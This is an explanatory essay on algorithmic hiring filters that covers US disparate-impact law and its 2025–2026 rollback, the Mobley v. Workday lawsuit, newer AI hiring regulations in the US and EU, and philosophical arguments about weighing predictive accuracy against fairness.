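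A criterion-related study must usually show a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level. A good filter can easily fail to meet this requirement because of range restriction. With 50 hires, the correlation has to reach 0.28, so a study of the interview in the earlier example, where the expected correlation is 0.23, would fall short nearly two thirds of the time. With thousands of hires, even a very weak test can pass. The guidelines ask for more than significance, including attention to how strongly test scores are related to job performance.

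Employers must also look for alternative procedures and, among those that are "substantially equally valid", should use the one with the least adverse impact. Courts have often relied on the guidelines, but these are the agencies' interpretation of Title VII and don't bind judges as the statute does.

### No adjustment of scores by race or sex

The 1991 Act also made it unlawful to adjust scores, use different pass marks or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This ruled out the most direct way to equalise selection rates. The US Employment Service had been reporting scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery as percentiles within each applicant's racial group. With a gap of 0.79 standard deviations between the White and Black averages, someone who scored exactly the White average would be at the 50th percentile if White and about the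 79th if Black.

This rules out the separate pass marks that Thorndike's and Cole's definitions of fairness would usually require. It doesn't mention choosing between tests or choosing weights that apply to everyone, and it is disputed whether those choices are legal when made *because of* the racial result.

In the leading case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven's fire department threw out the results of a promotion exam after White candidates had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" to believe it would have lost a disparate-impact case had it kept the results. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Choosing Pareto-optimal weights in advance seems closer to designing a test than to discarding its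 results. The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

Replacing screening models that fail the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics did, is prudent under the 1978 guidelines but might be unlawful under the Justice Department's reasoning.

### The federal retreat in 2025 and 2026

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability. The order's central claim, quoted in Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026), is that such liability "all but requires" employers to consider race and engage in racial balancing. The EEOC has since stopped disparate-impact investigations, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

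The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, issued its opinion on 9 June 2026 at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. It concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional and that disparate-impact liability can survive only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination. The two positions differ at every step of a case:

| | 1978 guidelines | Justice Department opinion |
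|---|---|---|
| Cause of the disparity | If the overall process has adverse impact, the employer works out which part caused it | The applicant proves that the specific practice caused it |
| Justification | A validity study that meets technical standards | Any reasonable link to a valid business purpose, with tests presumed job-related |
| Alternative | The employer looks for one that is substantially as valid | The applicant proves that one works just as well, taking cost into account |

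Since then, the agencies have been dismantling the older framework, though unevenly. On 24 June the White House renewed approval of the guidelines' record-keeping rules until June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). About a week later the EEOC said it planned to rescind both those rules and the guidelines, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026). The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations in July but still requires federal agencies to use job-related methods based on sound job analysis.

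Law360 reported that by October 2026 the proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. On 28 October the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on criminal records, effective immediately. It said in a press release that employers need not abandon lawful practices they adopted because of that guidance.

None of this repeals the 1991 Act. Seyfarth notes that an agency can't remove disparate-impact liability from the statute, and that existing rules apply until the EEOC finishes changing them. An Office of Legal Counsel opinion guides the executive branch, but courts can reject it and applicants can still bring their own lawsuits. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns employers that the opinion doesn't free them to stop monitoring their tests.

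### Arguments for and against the change

The Office of Legal Counsel mainly argues that because nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, an employer that fears being sued has reason to hire for certain racial numbers, which the Constitution forbids the government to encourage. It also objects to the cost of following the guidelines. Few small firms could run a criterion-related study, for which the guidelines list 34 essential items to document, including any correction for range restriction or unreliable ratings. The opinion quotes a description of such requirements as "incomprehensible" to the typical employer.

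The strongest objection is that the statute requires the *employer* to demonstrate that a practice is job-related. A presumption in the employer's favour comes close to restoring the lighter burden that Congress rejected in 1991. The opinion replies that courts should read a statute in a way that avoids a constitutional conflict. But its list of presumptively job-related requirements includes high-school graduation, one of the two requirements that the Court ruled against in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel explains *Griggs* as a case with a serious risk of hidden discriminatory intent, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced the new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That history does suggest such intent, but the Court said expressly that a lack of discriminatory intent would not save the requirements.

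A doctrine aimed at hidden intent is also poorly suited to software, because a model can learn to reject one group without anyone wanting it to. Epstein Becker Green reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the EEOC, has objected to the agency's new priorities partly because AI hiring tools can contain "inherent biases".

The incentive argument has force, as pymetrics' model checks illustrate. The evidence about accuracy makes the presumption harder to defend. Years of experience hardly predict performance, yet an employer could easily call experience a reasonable requirement. If courts adopted the presumption, employers would lose much of their legal reason to find out whether a filter with adverse impact works.

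The data available for detecting adverse impact may also shrink. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers give their workforce's race and sex. Lucas argues that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to diversify, while former Democratic commissioners say that the agency would lose a critical tool for finding discrimination (Olson and Savage, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). The reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they cannot show applicant selection rates, and the guidelines' record-keeping rules are more important for judging a filter.

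### Mobley v. Workday

The main court test of automated screening is a lawsuit against Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black applicant over 40 who has a disability, sued in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully more than 100 times through its platform. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

Workday doesn't employ the people it screens, so the first dispute was whether they could sue it. In July 2024 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers, but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*). The EEOC supported Mobley at that stage, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias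 Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

Three more plaintiffs have joined. The claims now cover race, sex, age and disability, under federal law and California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed the California claims to continue, even for applicants who live outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs had alleged a sufficient link to California because Workday designs and runs its tools from there. The judge also kept one plaintiff's claim that software can infer illness from clues such as medical leave, but dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim because she had added it without permission.

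The age claims have advanced furthest as a group case. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over opt in, and more than 15,000 have done so. The age claims rely on a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which the June 2026 opinion expressly leaves aside. Employers have an easier defence under that Act because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

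On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and refuse the wider classes. According to the summary of its filings in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that employers make the decisions and configure the tools differently, and that for most of those who opted in, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. Workday also says that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

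An individual applicant's rejection through Workday's platform doesn't show that an algorithm caused it. But that is little help in judging whether the scores have adverse impact, which depends on data the plaintiffs have struggled to get. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that lawyer-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests and refused to make the company hand over its customers' applicant data, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data they did obtain don't include it.

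Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The hearing concerns who may sue together. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

### Rules that ask for different evidence

Newer laws on hiring software mostly don't follow the three steps of *Griggs*. They differ in the evidence they ask for, and few ask whether the software predicts job performance:

| Rule | Proof of validity | Group statistics | Notice and explanation |
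|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Yes, if the filter has adverse impact | The applicant needs them to bring a case | No |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No | Yes, published each year | Notice only |
| California's civil rights regulations | As under Title VII | Not required, but testing counts as evidence | No |
| California's privacy regulations (from January 2027) | Only to rely on an exception | No | Both |
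| Colorado's 2026 law (from January 2027) | No | No | Both |
| EU AI Act (from December 2027) | Accuracy, on measures the developer chooses | Checks for bias, with no set ratio | Both |

New York City has enforced its law since July 2023. It requires an independent auditor to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, and the employer to publish a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio. Random selection would do well in this audit, and so might a tool with adverse impact in particular jobs, because auditors can pool data across jobs. Employers must also give applicants ten business days' notice and name the characteristics that the tool assesses. The law applies only if the software's output replaces human judgement or outweighs the other factors, so an employer may avoid it by giving recruiters more say.

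Enforcement has been weak. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but the city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reported 17 possible violations at 32 companies where the city had found one.

California applies its existing discrimination law to automated systems. Under regulations in force since October 2025, a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. Employers must keep the records for four years. Testing can help an employer's defense, but the regulations don't require it, and the privilege ruling in *Mobley* shows that a company may keep its tests secret.

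The state's privacy regulations will require larger businesses to tell applicants before software makes a hiring decision with little human involvement, and to explain the decision on request. Applicants can opt out unless an exception applies. One exception covers software that an employer uses only to assess ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The exception gives employers some reason to gather evidence of validity, though the regulations don't specify how strong that evidence must be.

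Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have made employers assess their systems for the risk of discrimination. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law on notice, explanations of adverse decisions, correction of errors and human review. These duties help individual applicants more directly than an impact ratio does, but an employer could meet them all with a filter that doesn't predict job performance. Mills reports that since October 2026 employers in Connecticut can't use the involvement of AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

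The EU AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers will have to manage risks, examine their training data for bias, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state how they measured it. Employers will have to assign trained people to oversee the system and tell applicants that they are using it. A rejected applicant will be able to ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. The Act doesn't require developers to measure accuracy in predicting job performance, so a developer might instead report how often its software agrees with recruiters, which wouldn't show whether either picks good workers.

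These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date for hiring systems to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act has already banned most AI that infers emotions in the workplace since February 2025. The European Commission's guidelines extend this ban to recruitment, so an employer in the EU can't use AI to score a video interview on how enthusiastic the applicant's face looks.

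## Which standard should come first

Some hiring laws require employers to show that their filters predict performance, some require them to show that the filters treat groups alike, and some require neither. Scholars also disagree about which standard should come first.

Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs. Fifty of them went to well-funded schools, and 30 of those would do the job well. The other 50 went to poorly funded schools, and only 10 of those would do it well, because this group had less chance to learn the skills. One employer holds a *lottery* and draws ten names from all 100. Another uses a *school filter* and draws ten names from only the 50 who went to well-funded schools.

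The lottery gives every applicant the same chance but does not predict performance, so about four of the ten hires do well. About six of ten do well under the school filter, although it relies on something applicants cannot change. The correlation between type of school and good performance is 0.41, close to the revised validity estimate for structured interviews.

### Accuracy first

The basic argument for putting accuracy first is that people with equal prospects should be treated equally. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote the psychologist Robert Guion, who wrote in 1966 that unfair discrimination occurs when people with equal chances of success in a job have unequal chances of getting it. The school filter passes this test on the information it uses, since everyone from the same type of school has the same chance. The lottery also passes, and ruling it out requires the separate moral claim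 that people with better prospects should have a better chance.

Guion recognised that nobody can observe a probability of success before hiring. The school filter rates the ten good workers from poorly funded schools as poor prospects, but a work sample might show that they are excellent ones.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that fairness doesn't require equal error rates. In his example, each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A program predicts heads for every coin labelled above 50%. The table shows the results if the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

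| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads | 75% for 12 people, 12.5% for 8 | 60% for 10 people, 40% for 10 |
| People who get heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 | 10 |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct predictions of heads | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |

If heads stands for doing a job well, the program rejects four times as many good workers from room B, even though both rooms have the same number of them. But it treats nobody worse because of their room, and no other program could predict better. Hedden concludes that fairness doesn't require equal error rates, equal precision or equal selection rates. Calibration is the only statistical rule Hedden considers and doesn't reject.

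Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reaches a similar conclusion using the example of a teacher who marks essays from two classes. Every essay deserves either an A or a B. In both classes, 80% of the teacher's Bs are correct. But the teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 essays that deserve an A in class 1, and to 4 of the 10 in class 2. Long argues that a wrongly marked student in class 2 has no reason to wish they had been in class 1, because the teacher used the same procedure for both, and so no student has a complaint about the unequal error rates.

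This argument depends on why the teacher misses more good essays in class 2. If those essays are closer to the borderline, Long seems to be right. But if class 2 learned a writing style that the teacher is bad at judging, its students could reasonably wish they had learned the other style. Similarly, a résumé screener might make more mistakes about one group because it is worse at assessing that group's qualifications.

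Hedden and Long also don't claim that every accurate filter is fair. Long says that people can object to a calibrated filter if it exposes them to a higher risk of error than necessary, or if someone chose it to make their group worse off. The good workers from poorly funded schools could make the first objection if the employer could afford to give every applicant a work-sample test. Someone who puts accuracy first should therefore reject the school filter when a better one is available, but may accept it otherwise.

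In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman objects that equal predictive accuracy concerns what people should believe, whereas fairness mostly concerns what they do. In one of Hellman's examples, a positive result on a medical test is correct for 75% of one group and 76% of another, but the test detects 91% of sick people in the first group and only 42% in the second. A doctor can trust a positive result about equally in both groups, but must also consider the harm from each type of mistake when deciding how to use the test.

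Hellman treats a different balance of false positives and false negatives across groups as a warning sign, not as unfairness in itself. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, so in practice both may advise finding out why the errors differ.

In *People are not coins*, Hertweck et al. (2023) reply to Hedden that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness rules. Coins do differ from applicants in an important way, because a coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas an applicant's score usually reflects how other people with similar records performed. Hedden acknowledges that the coin case is unrealistic, but answers that a single fair case that breaks a rule shows the rule isn't *always* necessary. That is correct, but it leaves open whether the rule is necessary in hiring.

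*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people shouldn't require calibration of an algorithm, because they don't ordinarily think a lack of calibration makes hiring unfairly biased. That ordinary view is weak evidence if people rarely have the data to notice when human judgements are miscalibrated.

### Fairness first

An employer may owe applicants something even when it gains nothing by providing it. The philosopher John Broome says a person has a *claim* to a good when fairness is a reason to give it to them. Claims can rest on merit, need or desert. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies this idea to jobs and other scarce goods.

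Under Broome's theory, two applicants with equal claims to one job should have equal chances of getting it. Broome finds it implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should have no chance at all, and so favours a lottery in which stronger claims bring better odds.

This theory rejects both employers' methods. The equal lottery ignores differences in the strength of claims, and the school filter gives half of the applicants no chance. Suppose claims depend only on estimated prospects, which are 60% for applicants from well-funded schools and 20% for the others. A weighted lottery would then give the first group three times the odds in each draw:

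| | Equal lottery | Weighted lottery | School filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a job, well-funded school | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Chance of a job, poorly funded school | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Hires who do well, out of ten | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objects that it would be very unfair if someone with a tiny claim beat someone with an overwhelming one in such a lottery. Jain and colleagues propose a partial lottery in response. For example, an employer with 20 jobs to fill could hire the ten strongest applicants and choose the other ten by lot from the next 20.

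Jain and colleagues tested partial lotteries on Swiss data, using models that predicted who would remain unemployed for at least a year and so might need help. Without a lottery, about 63% of the people the models selected did remain unemployed that long. Allocating half the places by lottery among people near the cutoff lowered this figure by less than one percentage point. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, lotteries that reduced accuracy by about 2% cut the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20%. Accuracy falls only slightly because people near the cutoff have similar predicted outcomes. It could fall more in hiring if an employer's filter distinguishes well between borderline applicants.

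Another argument for putting fairness first is that accurate measurements can reflect earlier injustice. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020), Hellman describes Aliyah, whose school was substandard because resources were distributed unjustly. As a result, she lacks skills that employers want. Hellman argues that an employer that rejects her for lacking those skills adds to the harm, and that this is a reason against doing so, although other reasons may outweigh it. More accurate data wouldn't help Aliyah, because the data about her are already correct.

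Hellman agrees that the state, which underfunded the school, is more responsible than the employer, but points out that the employer still chooses its hiring criteria and how much weight to give each one. The employer should act on the best evidence it has that injustice caused an applicant's disadvantage. It doesn't need proof, but its reason to act is weaker when the evidence is less certain. Hellman accepts that the principle may help only applicants who are slightly less qualified than their rivals.

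In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024), the economist Maximilian Kasy argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the employer's interest in profit. In his example, a company's software denies promotion to two Black employees because it predicts that one is more likely to have children and the other to care for older relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist then calls the software unbiased because it maximises profit. Kasy thinks people should instead ask how such decisions affect the welfare of those employees, especially if they are already worse off.

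The effects can grow when many employers follow the same predictions. *A broader view of discrimination*, a textbook chapter on machine learning and fairness, gives a hypothetical example in which chess skill is correlated with productivity among software engineers, perhaps only because professors steered chess players towards computer science. If most employers start to hire for chess skill, chess players will get more of the jobs that make people better engineers, which will help maintain the correlation that employers use to justify the filter.

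Hedden would reply that the unfairness may lie in society or in how people use predictions, and that changing the algorithm may not be the best remedy. For example, if a congestion charge hurts poorer drivers, a government can keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners. This argument is more convincing when someone provides the other remedy. Better school funding would come too late to help Aliyah, though it would help future applicants.

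### A minimum on one standard

An employer can use one standard as a minimum and the other to choose among the filters that meet it. Which standard comes first can make a large difference, as it does for the four hiring methods that De Corte and colleagues combined. If an employer first requires an impact ratio of 0.80 and then chooses the most accurate weights for the four methods, its hires will have an average performance of 0.47. If it first requires an average performance of at least 0.74 and then chooses the weights with the highest impact ratio, that ratio will be about 0.48.

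Long's argument implies a different minimum standard of fairness. The filter must be calibrated, and whoever sets its pass mark must give proper weight to applicants' interests, but the filter doesn't have to select groups at equal rates. Once it meets this standard, people can ask for it to be as accurate as possible.

A lottery meets any minimum for selection rates, at least over many draws. An employer that then picks the most accurate qualifying filter would use the lottery only if no filter with any validity qualified. A minimum for accuracy excludes the lottery from the start.

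One argument for an accuracy minimum is that a filter with no validity can't be fair, because it rejects people for no reason. Hedden agrees that treating someone worse for no reason can be unfair. The argument works well against a company that hires only people whose names begin with certain letters, an example from *A broader view of discrimination*. Applicants with the wrong initial are always rejected, and if the company presents its rule as a measure of talent, it also misleads them.

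The argument is weaker against an open lottery. The employer has a reason to use one if suitable applicants outnumber jobs, and an unlucky applicant may win the next draw. Long supports a lottery when the people choosing know who is suitable. If 150 suitable people want 120 places, each should face the same 20% risk of exclusion. But 60 of the 100 applicants in the hiring example would do the job badly. If the employer could easily identify them, including them in the draw would be unfair to the 40 who would do it well.

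A fairness minimum that forbade employers to use traits applicants can't change would be too broad, since it would prevent an airline from testing pilots' eyesight. Long describes a caving trip that is dangerous for people over six feet tall, where the organiser estimates height from stride length. Tall people can't change their height, but being excluded protects them.

Height is directly relevant to the caving trip, whereas the school filter uses schooling as a proxy for skills. The stronger objections to the school filter are that the employer could test those skills directly and that an earlier injustice helped create the difference. Still, being unable to change a trait matters to applicants, because someone rejected for their childhood school can't improve their chances the way someone rejected for weak spreadsheet skills could by taking a course.

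Any fixed minimum also lets a small difference decide which filter is chosen. If the required impact ratio is 0.80, an employer must reject a very accurate filter with a ratio of 0.79 in favour of an inaccurate one with a ratio of 0.80. Whoever sets the minimum is already deciding how much of one standard to give up for the other.

### Weighing the two openly

Darlington, Petersen and Novick all wanted employers to make their value judgements explicit. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that Linn agreed, warning in 1976 that every model of fair selection already contains values.

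Kasy offers a way to include applicants in the calculation. Society would judge a hiring policy by its effects on people's welfare, usually giving more weight to gains for those who are worse off. Kasy notes that it could also give some weight to the employer's profit. For the ten jobs, a simple version would be:

value of a hire = w × chance of doing well + (1 − w) × value of the job to the applicant

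Suppose the job is worth 1 to someone from a well-funded school and 1.5 to someone from a poorly funded school, who has fewer alternatives. The weight on the employer's interest, w, then determines whom to hire:

| Weight on the employer's interest | Value of hiring from a well-funded school | Value of hiring from a poorly funded school |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

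Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the best policy from hiring only from the poorly funded schools to hiring only from the well-funded ones, yet nobody can measure this weight. Under this calculation, a lottery is as good as the best policy only at a weight of about 0.56, where the two groups tie and any way of choosing is equally good. Someone who thinks that having a chance matters in itself would have to add it as another goal. Jain and colleagues suggest this as a way for people who normally compare total benefits to take claims into account.

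A supporter of Broome's theory would still object that a large enough gain for the employer can cancel an applicant's claim. A defender of open weights can answer that any choice of filter implies a trade-off, which people can challenge only if they can see it.

### Who should decide

The employer knows the job best and pays for bad hires, but applicants bear most of the cost of wrongful rejections. Long gives a formula for setting a pass mark that takes both kinds of mistake into account. Applied to hiring, it becomes:

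lowest acceptable chance of success = a ÷ (a + b)

An employer minimizes expected harm by accepting applicants whose chance of doing well is at least *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the harm from hiring someone who does badly and *b* is the harm from rejecting someone who would do well. Suppose that for a shop *a* is 1 and *b* is only 0.25, because another good applicant is usually available. The shop would require an 80% chance of success. If counting the applicant's own loss raises *b* to 1, the required chance falls to 50%. This reasoning is most useful when the employer can let more people through, as at the interview stage. When the number of jobs is fixed, accepting one applicant means rejecting another.

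Software vendors may make some of these decisions. *A broader view of discrimination* describes government agencies that buy machine-learning systems much as they would hire a contractor to build a bridge, even though the systems effectively make policy. Similarly, a vendor's default pass mark can determine how an employer balances the two kinds of mistake without anyone there discussing it.

Applicants have a good case for being involved, because they bear the consequences and software often gives them little chance to argue back. But their interests conflict. People from well-funded schools gain from the school filter, and unqualified applicants may prefer a lottery. It may be fairer to ask people before they know how a filter would treat them. The survey of US job seekers by Wang and colleagues came fairly close to this by asking about imaginary hiring systems. However, a vote among applicants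 would leave out customers, patients and future colleagues.

Public rules can protect all of these groups and keep employers from losing business for acting fairly. Hellman makes this point about life insurance for victims of domestic abuse, who face a higher risk of death. If one insurer charges them the normal rate and spreads the cost across its customers, some customers may switch to cheaper rivals. A law that requires every insurer to do the same removes that risk. An employer that hires less experienced applicants and trains them could also lose customers to cheaper rivals.

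But legislators know less than employers about particular jobs, and a single rule may suit some jobs badly. As a compromise, the public could set minimum standards, and employers could consult applicants and staff before choosing among the filters that meet them. The public would still have to decide how demanding those standards should be.

### A surgeon and a shop assistant

The case for putting accuracy first is stronger for surgeons, because a bad surgeon can kill patients. Long's formula can justify very different pass marks for different jobs. To use invented numbers, if hiring a bad surgeon is 19 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, a candidate needs a 95% chance of success to pass, but if the two mistakes are equally harmful for a shop assistant, the candidate needs a 50% chance.

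Accuracy in choosing surgeons serves patients, who have claims of their own, as well as the hospital's profit. Hellman similarly says that how strong the reason against compounding injustice is depends on the job and on the likely effects of hiring someone less qualified. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* quotes a 1969 US ruling on a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs. The court allowed employers to carry past discrimination forward only as far as "safety and efficiency require". A hospital can make a strong argument from safety, while a shop would usually have to rely on efficiency.

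Even for high-stakes jobs, some accurate filters aren't justified. A hospital hiring a surgeon can examine applicants' training and results, so it has little excuse for relying on where they went to school as children. The stakes are also high for the applicants, who may have spent years preparing for the work. A shop that can train most people in a week has a better case for a lottery among everyone who meets its basic requirements, because they probably have similar claims to the job and a hiring mistake is easier to correct.

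The public also has more reason to set detailed standards for surgeons, because patients often can't judge a surgeon's ability. For shop assistants, the public could leave more of the choice to employers. Even in medicine, the right method may depend on the stage of selection. Jain and colleagues note that some medical schools have admitted students by lottery. A school can use a lottery safely if it tests students properly before they operate on anyone.
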